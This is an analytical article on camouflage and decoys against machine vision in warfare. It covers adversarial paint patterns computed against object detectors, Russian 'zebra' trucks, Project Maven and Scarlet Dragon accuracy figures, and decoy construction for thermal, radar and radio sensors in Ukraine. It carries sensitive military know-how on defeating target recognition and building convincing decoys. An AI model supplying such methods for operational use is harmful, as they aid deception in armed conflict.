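Saab claims more in its advertising than its engineers have measured. The company says its most advanced nets protect against detection across the full electromagnetic spectrum. In White (2022), *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a trade magazine article, a Saab director mentions an "80% reduction of a sensor's capability to detect", without specifying the sensor, net or test. If this means the strength of a radar echo, an 80 per cent reduction is 7 decibels, which the denser net of 2011 achieved and the more open one did not. If it means the range at which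 a radar can detect a vehicle, the echo would have to be 28 decibels weaker, a factor of 625, because range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength. The denser net's 11 to 13 decibels would roughly halve the range.

Saab is more cautious about recognition software. Its *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI* acknowledges that the printed patterns on mass-produced nets repeat at regular intervals, which could make the nets easier for AI to find. A recogniser that has learned what a particular net looks like can find it even when the vehicle underneath is hidden. Saab has a commercial reason to raise the problem if it plans to sell a solution, but the Munich results make the concern plausible.

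## Does paint meant to confuse machine vision work outside the laboratory?

On present evidence, paint meant to confuse machine vision has only a weak effect outside the laboratory. When researchers in Xi'an wrapped a real car in a pattern computed to defeat detectors, the worst-affected detector missed it in 17 per cent of outdoor photographs, compared with 4 per cent for the unwrapped car. In simulation, the pattern had raised that detector's miss rate to 60 per cent. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the striped trucks that Russia put on the roads of occupied Ukraine in 2026.

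### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

A soldier can paint a truck to confuse recognition software without knowing anything about that software. White stripes over army green make the truck look unlike those in the training data, but its shape, size and shadow stay the same, so the software may still detect it.

Adversarial camouflage is designed against a particular recogniser. The designers place a 3D computer model of the vehicle in a simulated scene, render it from many viewpoints and run the recogniser on each image. They then calculate how a small colour change at each point on the surface would alter the recogniser's confidence that the image shows a vehicle, adjust the colours to lower it, and repeat to make the average confidence across viewpoints as low as possible. Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, designed patterns for trucks this way, using the game engine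 Unreal Engine 5.

Norwegian work on warships shows that a computed pattern can look much like dazzle paint. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military ships from civilian ones and a second to generate patterns that would confuse it. They found the patterns very effective. In a follow-up, *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) tested such patterns on more networks. The researchers, most of them at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, edited the patterns into part of the hull or superstructure in greyscale photographs of six frigates and did not paint any ships.

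One striped pattern made the network it was computed against label five of the six frigates as civilian. When the researchers pasted a plain checkerboard into the same area, every network still labelled the frigates as military with high confidence. The networks had to pass this check before the main test, so it is weaker evidence than an independent trial, but it suggests that bold contrast alone isn't enough to change the label.

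The striped pattern was also much less effective against other networks. A deeper network trained on the same 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships mislabelled one frigate in six, and three networks trained on 93,000 pictures of many kinds of ship mislabelled none. A pattern computed against one of those three gave mixed results, which the researchers call inconclusive. A pattern computed against four networks at once led each of them to label at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but none mislabelled all six. The researchers didn't test that pattern on any other network. In all these tests, the software had only two labels to choose from.

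A larger experiment gives a better idea of how much the computation adds. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, edited photographs so that vehicles resembled their surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or a building. Restyling alone cut one detector's average precision on everyday photographs from 85.6 to between 65 and 67. When the team also optimised the edits against that detector, average precision fell to between 15 and 17. On aerial pictures of cars, restyling cut average precision from 98.3 to 92.4 or 77.2, depending on the method, and optimised edits cut it to 27.5 or below.

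The detector's performance therefore fell partly because of the odd appearance but mostly because of the computation. The figures don't apply directly to zebra stripes, because these vehicles resembled their surroundings instead of standing out from them.

### Why computed patterns weaken outdoors

Some of the loss comes from printing, because screens can show colours that inks can't reproduce. Designers therefore measure how far each colour in the pattern is from the nearest printable one and adjust those that are furthest off. Sunlight, shine and dirt then change the colours again.

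Viewing angle matters because a camera captures only part of a vehicle at once, and most surfaces at a slant. A pattern that has to work from every side is a compromise, so it may not be the best one for the angle from which a drone approaches.

Distance removes fine detail. If a truck seven metres long is 30 pixels across, each pixel covers about 23 centimetres, and anything narrower merges with its neighbours. *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Norwegian team's ship patterns fooled the network less as the team degraded them more. The patterns tolerated added noise better than the loss of contrast and resolution that haze and distance cause. The team had some early success in making patterns sturdier by degrading them during design. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*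 (2025) notes that the simulation samples the surface more densely at some distances than at others, which makes it hard to design one pattern for all of them.

An army will also seldom have a copy of the enemy's recogniser. A pattern exploits quirks of the network used to design it, which another network may not share. *PhyCamo*, a paper on designing such patterns, lists weak transfer between networks among the field's main problems, along with the gap between digital and physical performance. However, the edits that Fang and colleagues computed against one detector, Faster R-CNN, also cut the average precision of another, YOLOv8, from 95.4 to 19.3 on aerial pictures. Those edits were digital and made separately for each photograph, whereas a painted truck has to carry the same pattern everywhere.

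A pattern must also be practical to paint. In tests on synthetic overhead images, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that more practical camouflage was less effective against detectors. Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute IOSB, told Saab that adversarial effects are sometimes "quite fragile in the real world". Schwegmann still expects such patterns to become more important as an addition to ordinary camouflage.

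### A wrapped car and a set of projected patterns

The Xi'an test is the most direct measurement of this loss. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a Peugeot 307 saloon in matt film printed with a computed pattern. They believe it was the first test with published figures to cover a whole real vehicle in such a pattern. The pattern was designed against an older detector, YOLOv3. It was also designed for a different car, and this version was made for a 1:24 scale model, so the researchers had to enlarge, stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot.

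They photographed the car facing north, south, east and west, from close up, from farther away and from a rooftop about two storeys high. The 394 pictures show the car both bare and wrapped. They ran standard detectors, trained on everyday photographs, with a declaration threshold of 0.25. For three detectors, they compared the results with earlier ones from simulation and a scale model. The table gives the share of vehicles each detector missed, first without the pattern and then with it.

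| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The pattern added 31 percentage points to YOLOv5's miss rate in simulation and 13 on the real car, while for RT-DETR it added 50 points in simulation and 2.5 on the real car. The smaller real-world effect may be partly because the real pictures were easier, since the detectors also missed the car without the pattern far less often in reality than in simulation.

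The smaller changes may be due to chance or the weather. The researchers photographed the wrapped car about a week after the bare one, because it took time to print and fit the film, and they couldn't reproduce the light or the camera positions exactly. Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the wrapped car less often than the bare one, by 1.4 and 3.2 points. If differences between the sessions can move a result by 3 points in the wrong direction, they could also explain all of RT-DETR's change. They are less likely to explain YOLOv5's 13-point change.

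The scale-model results are inconsistent. YOLOv5 missed the patterned model less often than the bare one, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 97 to 45 per cent. A test on toy-sized vehicles is evidently a poor guide to how the same pattern will perform on full-sized ones.

When the pattern worked, the detector either reported nothing or gave the car a label such as "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase". When it failed, the detector's confidence score often still fell, in one example from 0.90 to 0.74. A score of 0.74 counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.25 but would be a miss at 0.8. Di and colleagues think the detector recognised the car by its outline and the parts they couldn't cover, such as the windows, wheels and headlights. A drone filming the car would capture many pictures of it, so a miss rate of 17 per cent per picture would offer little protection unless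 the misses came in long runs.

The team took another 200 pictures of the wrapped car as evening fell. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6 per cent of these, less than half its daytime miss rate. Di and colleagues suggest that the camera could no longer pick up the fine detail of the pattern. But the evening pictures were probably easier for the detectors for other reasons too, because Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car in only 0.5 per cent of them, whereas it had missed even the bare car in 13.6 per cent of daytime pictures. The team gives no evening results for a bare car.

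In 26 pictures taken from above by a small drone, various detectors labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. Di and colleagues plausibly argue that the pattern works better from overhead because the camera sees mostly the roof and little of the wheels or grille. This result is the most relevant to drones but also the least complete, because they report no miss rates and no overhead pictures of the bare car. Detectors trained on everyday photographs might also mistake an unwrapped car for a phone from that angle.

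Fang and colleagues also tested their patterns on physical objects, projecting them in near-darkness onto 3D-printed model vehicles 180 millimetres long and photographing the result with a phone. The detector's score for the vehicle fell below the threshold in all 15 test pictures, which the researchers report as a 100 per cent success rate.

That figure depends heavily on the detection threshold. The researchers used the values that had worked best on their validation pictures, 0.948 for aerial scenes and 0.806 for ground-level ones. Some camouflaged vehicles scored up to about 0.55 in the aerial scenes and about 0.71 in the ground-level ones. These scores would have counted as detections at the 0.25 threshold that Di and colleagues used. The set-up also removed most of what weakens a pattern outdoors. The team computed each pattern from a photograph of the model, projected it back onto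 the same model and kept the camera close to the projector, so angle, distance and light hardly changed. The test shows that a pattern can still work after being projected and photographed with a phone, but it is weak evidence about paint on a moving truck.

Fang and colleagues also asked people which of several edited vehicles best matched its surroundings or a reference object, and people most often chose the one edited with the team's own method. The team did not test whether people would overlook the vehicles. Only software made the errors in both experiments.

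### Tyres on bombers

Armies have tried cruder methods in the field. Around August 2023, Russian crews began covering bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the middle of its fuselage. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that the defence news site TWZ was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones, some of which were thought to find their targets by matching the camera's view to a stored image.

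In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that when tyres are placed on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore gave this as an example in a discussion of AI models and their data.

Newdick treats this as confirmation of TWZ's theory, but the quoted words don't confirm it. Moore was talking about vision models in general and named no particular model, test or failed attack. The remark also concerns recognition, whereas a seeker that matches images can work without identifying its target as a plane. Tyres could defeat a recogniser by hiding the smooth surfaces and clean edges it learned from pictures of aircraft. They could also defeat an image-matching seeker by making the aircraft differ from the stored picture, until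 someone loaded a newer one.

The tyres evidently did not deceive people, since analysts could identify both the bomber and the tyres in satellite images. Moore's statement is good evidence that specialists took the problem seriously, but not that tyres ever saved an aircraft. Neither Moore nor Newdick describes a weapon that missed because of them.

Russia has also used paint at its bases. Newdick mentions warships in Crimea with shading meant to break up their silhouettes. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that Russian forces painted outlines of aircraft and submarines to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

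### Striped trucks on the road from Crimea

Pictures of Russian army trucks in vivid paint began to circulate on social media at the end of May 2026. They showed Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, some with fairly straight zebra stripes and others with leaf-like swirls. According to Newdick, the paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. White paint, perhaps with some black, went over the standard dark green. 24 Канал reported that the trucks were on the "Novorossiya" road, which runs from Crimea towards Mariupol, Taganrog and the Rostov region.

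Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Its drones included the Hornet, an American-made model with software that can help an operator pick a target. The explanation for the paint comes from pro-Russian bloggers. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) quotes one who called it an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. It also quotes a blogger who thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but said only combat would show whether it did. Newdick calls the paint improvised, and these reports give no sign that anyone computed the patterns to defeat the Hornet's recognition software.

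Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint makes vehicles look unlike the examples a detector was trained on, and may work better than many people realise. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector's performance. Military recognisers may be especially easy to confuse this way because, De Cubber said, developers keep them narrow so that a system trained on military buses doesn't generalise to school buses. This makes the system less likely to attack a civilian bus, but more likely to miss an army truck that looks unusual.

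The paint would help most while software is searching on its own, because an operator supervising several drones may never see a truck that the software doesn't flag. Covering the wheels may also help a little, since uncovered wheels seem to have been among the parts that gave the Peugeot away. At long range, though, narrow stripes would blur to grey, and the recogniser's image would show a truck-shaped object in an unusual colour.

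A person watching the video will notice a striped truck far more easily than a green one, and the stripes mark it as Russian on a road that civilians also use. 24 Канал reported in a headline that the paint helps Ukrainian drones. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. If so, the paint protects a truck only when it keeps the operator from looking at it. Once the operator has chosen the truck, bold stripes might even help software stay locked onto it.

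Paint also does little against thermal cameras. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told Modern Ghana that dazzle camouflage would offer very little protection against drones that rely mainly on heat. Most ordinary paints radiate heat about equally well whatever their colour, and the engine stays hot. In strong sun, white stripes may stay cooler than dark ones and show up faintly in the thermal image, but they won't hide the truck. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces heat. None of the reports includes test results for either factor.

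Developers can also train a recogniser to look for the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a drone could treat any striped truck as hostile. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a study by IQT, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, tested a similar idea. It pasted ten published adversarial patches onto 1,667 satellite images, trained a detector to look for them and found that they were easy to detect. The test was digital, and no patches were printed or painted. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. How long a pattern stays useful depends on how quickly each side adapts. The swirls may already have been a variation on the stripes.

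The firmest statement against the paint comes from a Ukrainian commander with an interest in dismissing it. ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak television report, quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk of the 422nd unmanned systems regiment, who said that Ukrainian drones would hit "zebras, ostriches or rhinos" alike. Kolesnyk gave no figures. His argument that accuracy decides an attack applies to targets someone has already found, so it doesn't address the claim that the paint might stop software from finding the truck.

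As of early December 2026, no figures on losses of painted and unpainted trucks appear to be public, and coverage of the paint seems to date almost entirely from June. The attacks continued, and on 3 December the Russian military channel Звезда (2026) showed a Hornet that a Russian crew had shot down with a machine gun, of the type Ukraine was using against traffic on the Novorossiya road. Even a count of burnt-out striped trucks would not show whether the paint works without data on how many were on the road, how often they drove it, and whether a person or a recogniser had selected each truck that was hit.

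## What have military exercises shown about decoys and machine recognition?

Exercises have repeatedly shown that decoys can draw fire from trained opponents, but those opponents were people, usually acting on radio signals. The best-known American exercise with image recognition, Scarlet Dragon, began with an algorithm finding an inflatable tank in a satellite picture so that a launcher could strike it. The organisers had placed the tank as a target and counted its detection as a success. The fullest public accounts of these exercises don't report how often an image recogniser mistook decoys for real targets or missed vehicles under nets.

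### Building a decoy for each sensor

The simplest way to imitate a vehicle for an ordinary camera is with a picture. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *Army Figures It Can Outsmart the Enemy With Fake Tanks, Plastic Soldiers* describes American decoys made from enlarged photographs of real equipment, which looked convincing at a glance. An upright picture has the right outline only from the front. It appears half its true height to a drone camera looking down at 60 degrees, and as a thin line from directly overhead.

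Inflatables and wooden shells look right from every side but are harder to carry. In January 2023, American soldiers and engineering students worked on a decoy Bradley infantry fighting vehicle that one squad could carry and set up. They split into three teams to work on appearance, heat and radio emissions, according to Knight (2024) in *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military*. The appearance team used materials from hardware stores.

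A thermal camera also shows where the heat is, so a heater in the middle of a canvas tank warms it in the wrong pattern. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025), by a US Army intelligence trainer, suggests that a crew towing a fake generator on a trailer pipe in exhaust from the towing vehicle, let it escape through a dummy exhaust port, and drape a net over both.

Supplying enough power to heat a decoy is a problem when no engine is available. In still air, a surface loses very roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. Keeping two square metres of fake engine cover 15 °C warmer therefore takes about 300 watts, and wind can double or triple that. Even at 300 watts, heating the cover through a ten-hour night takes 3 kilowatt-hours, or about 15 kilograms of lithium batteries.

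Radar decoys can be much smaller than the objects they imitate. Three metal plates that meet like the corner of a box send a radar pulse straight back to the sender. The strongest echo from three triangular plates is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

Here a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner, λ is the wavelength, and σ is the radar cross-section, which expresses the strength of an echo as an area. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, half-metre edges give a cross-section of about 290 square metres, roughly what a truck might return. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) notes that Russia's unarmed decoy drones carry a Luneburg lens, a layered ball that returns pulses in a similar way over a wide range of angles. The lens gives a foam aircraft an echo close to that of an armed drone.

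A corner reflector may be enough to fool a radar that measures only an echo's location and strength. An imaging radar would show the reflector as a single bright point, but a truck as a cluster of points. A decoy maker would have to arrange several reflectors to imitate that cluster, and they might look convincing from only a few directions.

Radio signals often reveal command posts. Dolan explains that American vehicles report their positions through terminals that transmit constantly, and that soldiers wrongly assume these weak signals are undetectable. When a group of terminals stays in one place, a signals analyst can classify it as a command post. A fake command post therefore needs some real terminals and voice radios. The crew can operate the voice radios by wire from several hundred metres away. With a relay cable, the fake post can also rebroadcast the real post's traffic while the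 real post transmits at low power.

Analysts also look for signs that someone is using the equipment. Dolan recommends adding tents, broken antennas, worn-out power cables and trailers with fuel cans. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* concludes from historical cases that deception works best when it combines physical displays, including tracks, with radio traffic, sounds and the behaviour of a real unit. In Ukraine, crews stay near fake Patriot air defence batteries to move the launchers and tend them after a strike.

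Much of this effort is directed at human analysts. A recogniser that processes one frame at a time won't detect that a launcher has stood still for a week, but some larger systems compare images over time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting project, highlights significant changes in where objects are.

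### Cheap decoys and expensive ones

Two American air defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, argue for "medium-fidelity" decoys in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. These are wooden or metal copies, fitted with parts from broken equipment, that look real from a drone at altitude. Jamming and the threat of being shot down have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so a decoy needs less detail. Even if the enemy later notices wooden missiles in the strike video, the real unit has already had time to fire or move.

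Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer, made a similar argument in about 2019 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Mills thought the American services favoured expensive decoys because they expected modern sensors to expose simple ones, and that this was the wrong standard because a decoy only has to complicate the enemy's decisions for a while. Mills added that even sensors linked to AI can be fooled, but the example was an experiment on a Tesla's self-driving functions, which is poor evidence about target recognition. Mills also cites a warning from the 1980s, when most units that received inflatable decoys left them sealed in the supply room to avoid having to account for missing parts.

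A more expensive decoy makes sense when the enemy can look several times with different sensors, and Alexander and Burlison accept that some conflicts will require very realistic decoys. It also makes sense when there are few real targets to imitate. Ukraine had received only seven Patriot batteries by October 2025, so 50 decoy batteries would not be plausible.

A recogniser may treat every copy of a decoy design in much the same way, so training it on one design could make all the copies less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade has $100,000 to spend. It can buy 50 simple decoys at $2,000 each, of which the recogniser mistakes 40 per cent for real targets, or two elaborate ones at $50,000 each, of which it mistakes 90 per cent. The simple decoys produce 20 false declarations on average and the elaborate ones 1.8. If the developers then train the recogniser on pictures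 of the simple design and it mistakes only 3 per cent of those decoys for real targets, the 50 decoys produce an average of 1.5 false declarations, slightly fewer than the two elaborate ones. Decoys that units build from scrap may be harder to train against, since no two are quite alike.

### Scarlet Dragon and the inflatable tank

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, started the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first live exercise, in which soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system passed the target data to a Marine missile launcher, which struck the tank.

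The exercise showed that a target found in a satellite image could be sent digitally to another service's launcher, though passing the data took 743 minutes. Later rounds made the transfer much faster. In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said that it now took less than a minute.

The exercise didn't test whether the algorithm could tell a decoy from a tank. The surrogate target was itself a standard type of decoy, so the organisers could not score a false declaration. The one success is also weak evidence of how well the algorithm detects targets, because it is statistically consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 5 per cent.

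The target's identity is also uncertain. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which repeats the opening of a Bloomberg report, describes a summer evening in 2020 when an AI program scanned satellite pictures and asked soldiers to confirm its choice of target, a decommissioned tank. They agreed, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. C4ISRNET (2021) dates the first test-fire to December 2020, so these may have been two events. If the target was a real tank, the algorithm and the soldiers were both right. If it was the inflatable, the algorithm accepted a decoy, though the soldiers may well have known it was one, since it was on their own range.

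By October 2021 the exercise had grown to several ranges between Virginia and Georgia, with thousands of potential targets across about 7,200 square kilometres. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) reported that F-35 aircraft would drop two live bombs on range targets that the software had selected. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, said an earlier experiment had set out to count how many targets the team could find in an hour, but that the better measure was how many decisions it could make. An area that large would have been ideal for measuring false declarations, since even one per 100 square kilometres would have produced 72. The article gives neither a count of false declarations nor a detection rate.

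Speed has remained the main measure of success. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. A decoy would then have to withstand only about a minute of scrutiny, which strengthens the case for medium-fidelity decoys.

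The exercise has since broadened. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports that the December 2025 round covered drones, defences against them, and the delivery of target data to launchers arriving by aircraft. St Clair's account for the Army doesn't mention decoys. Sean Benson, an imagery technician who took part, said approvingly that it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps people try out new equipment but makes it hard to measure how often systems accept decoys as real targets.

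### The Maven figures of 2024

The most quoted figures for Maven's accuracy come from the same Bloomberg report, published in February 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60 and 84 per cent, but for "objects" in general. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other terrain.

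These figures compare software with people, and neither summary mentions decoys or nets. "Correctly identify" could mean the share of tanks that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and neither summary gives a declaration threshold or a rate of false declarations. The summaries also give no figure for soldiers in snow. If the soldiers' score also fell sharply, snow may have made the tanks hard to see, but if it stayed near 84 per cent, the more likely cause of Maven's lower score was a lack of snowy pictures in the training data.

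The figures also don't show how well Maven and a soldier would do together. If the figures are detection rates and the errors are independent, only 6.4 per cent of tanks (0.4 × 0.16) would be missed by both. The real share would probably be higher, because a tank half hidden by trees is hard for either to find.

Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to Maven in late 2026. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, gives more details, but many of them are older than that figure. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell, without anyone having to hide, from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

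The algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The review doesn't specify whether they missed these tanks or reported them as working vehicles. If they reported them as working vehicles, burnt-out hulls near the front would act as free decoys.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. During one raid, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. This is a single anecdote about concealment, but the software and the observers were apparently viewing the same scene.

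The more recent public figures measure volume. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after developers added large language models, and that the ability to check its results was quietly eroding. The higher rate averages one target about every 17 seconds. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the recogniser mistakes a decoy for a real target under those conditions, a person may not check it closely.

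### Decoys against an opposing force

At the US Army's training centres, visiting brigades fight mock battles against an opposing force that imitates a capable enemy. These exercises give better evidence about deception than Scarlet Dragon because the opposing force doesn't know which targets are false. The checks it makes before firing vary between centres.

In August 2024 the 2nd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took 250 decoys to an exercise in Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel James Stultz, told Defense News (2024) that the opposing force fired half its artillery at ground where the decoys were. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the brigade had also strapped Raspberry Pis, $30 hobby computers, to small drones and used them as electronic decoys. The opposing force would detect a signal and fire on it without looking at the source. The decoys therefore fooled signal-finding equipment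 and the people who trusted it. A Raspberry Pi doesn't look like a command post, so a single picture from a drone might have exposed it.

The same year, an armoured brigade recorded the emissions of its own command posts and played them back at the National Training Center in California, from places where it expected the enemy to look. DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools* reports that the opposing force attacked the fake command post and exposed its own position. The brigade's commander, Colonel Jim Armstrong, never had to move the real command post because of enemy fire or contact.

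Dolan, who works at that centre, explains how its opposing force normally finds targets. Ground sensors pick up radio emissions, and a Gray Eagle drone then flies over to confirm what is there, staying only as long as necessary. An intelligence cell passes confirmed targets to the artillery. Image recognition software could do part of the confirmation, but Dolan does not describe any such software.

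When the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division trained at Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025, it hid its real guns and placed radio emitters beside inflatable M777 howitzers some distance away. The brigade's commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, says in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* that the opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that guns were there, and fired at the decoys on three occasions. He says the brigade's radars tracked the rounds, and its artillery then destroyed the enemy guns in simulation.

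The deception in this case fooled both a signal-finding system, which located a signal that seemed to come from artillery, and a drone operator or scout, who then took an inflatable gun for a real one. Glonek doesn't mention any recognition software. The account also doesn't say how many decoys the brigade put out or how often the opposing force inspected one and rejected it, so the three firings might have followed most of the inspections or only a small share.

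The signal had also shaped what the observers expected to see. Someone looking for a howitzer who finds a howitzer-shaped object in the right place has little reason to doubt it. A recogniser scores the image without that hint unless its developers combine radio and image data. If they do, a fake signal could raise a mediocre inflatable's score above the threshold for declaring a target. The result from Germany can't show which effect would be larger.

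The armoured brigade from the California exercise took a more complete fake command post to Hohenfels in May 2025. A spokesperson said it had physical and electromagnetic components, and that its designers wanted it to imitate as many as possible of the nine "forms of contact" in Army doctrine, which include visual and electronic contact. DefenseScoop reported this plan before the exercise, so its article doesn't include results.

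### Project Convergence and later exercises

In early 2024 the Army tested a radio decoy called MAGPIE at Project Convergence, its main series of experiments with new technology. MAGPIE records the signals of a command post or any other transmitter and rebroadcasts them from another place. It is meant to deceive enemy signal collectors and does not affect image recognisers. Knight writes that it can imitate units from a company to a division, but gives no result for the test.

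The 2025 experiment concentrated on the opposite problem, recognising unfamiliar signals. DefenseScoop's *Army evaluates several evolving electronic warfare concepts at Project Convergence* (2025) reports that a team took a few days to develop a software module and load it onto several electronic warfare systems, which could then automatically classify an anomalous signal they hadn't been able to handle before. Preparing a countermeasure to an unknown signal could previously take months. Better versions of this machine recognition might one day expose a rebroadcast command post, but the article doesn't describe a test against a decoy. The July 2026 experiment focused mainly on a new command-and-control network, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*.

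Army Recognition reported that in November 2025 a US Marine radio battalion in the Nevada desert practised finding air defences with electronic warfare and other sensors, using full-scale decoys resembling Russian S-300 and Chinese HQ-9 systems as targets. If the organisers had also run image recognition software on the range, they could have tested with little extra effort whether it classified the decoys as real systems.

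Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported in October that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Maurin, who worked in a command post in Ukraine and later founded a decoy company, argued the same month that armies should try to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. Maurin has a commercial reason to believe that this works, but is careful about the evidence. In Ukraine, Maurin saw people react to a fake radio call, and the article presents deceiving automated classifiers as a proposal that nobody has yet demonstrated in battle.

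## What do reports from Ukraine show about deceiving people and machines?

Decoys in Ukraine have deceived people many times. Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of a rocket launcher within weeks in 2022, according to one account. But no public report appears to document an automated recogniser selecting a decoy by itself. Most drones in wide use don't select their own targets, so most published strikes on decoys couldn't be examples of this. When a drone does select its own target, its owners may be able to read its log, but they have little reason to publish it.

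### Which drones choose their own targets

Most machine vision at the front only keeps a lock on a target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported in August that both sides had so far used it at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukrainian units can order machine-vision equipment from a state online market. The news site ForUA relayed a count of 46 AI products there, including modules for target recognition and automatic terminal guidance.

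Headlines often blur this distinction. Radio Svoboda put "already without an operator" in the headline of its October report on Ukrainian military AI, but the serviceman it quoted was describing cueing software.

The Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply roads, is harder to classify. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, told the state broadcaster Vesti in July 2026 that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to software, which might well pick a bus full of children. In October he gave a more technical account, which the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported. He said the Hornet flies a set distance from its launch point, turns along a road stored in its map, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object in its database. He also said that Ukraine uses Starlink satellite terminals on Hornets to monitor them.

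If Kuzyakin is right about the satellite link, an operator could also approve or reject the software's choice. That would fit the statement by a spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 programme that a human always authorises a strike. Each side has an interest in its own version, since Russia wants the drone to look indiscriminate and Ukraine wants it to look controlled. In both versions, a recogniser could search the road first. A decoy there would have to fool the recogniser and then, if Ukraine's version is correct, a person.

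Hornet attacks could in principle provide a lot of evidence. 24 Канал reported in early September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If only one in a hundred had attacked a dummy, that would be more than 100 cases.

The Russian Molniya strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July is the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where its software was reportedly to look for propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by.

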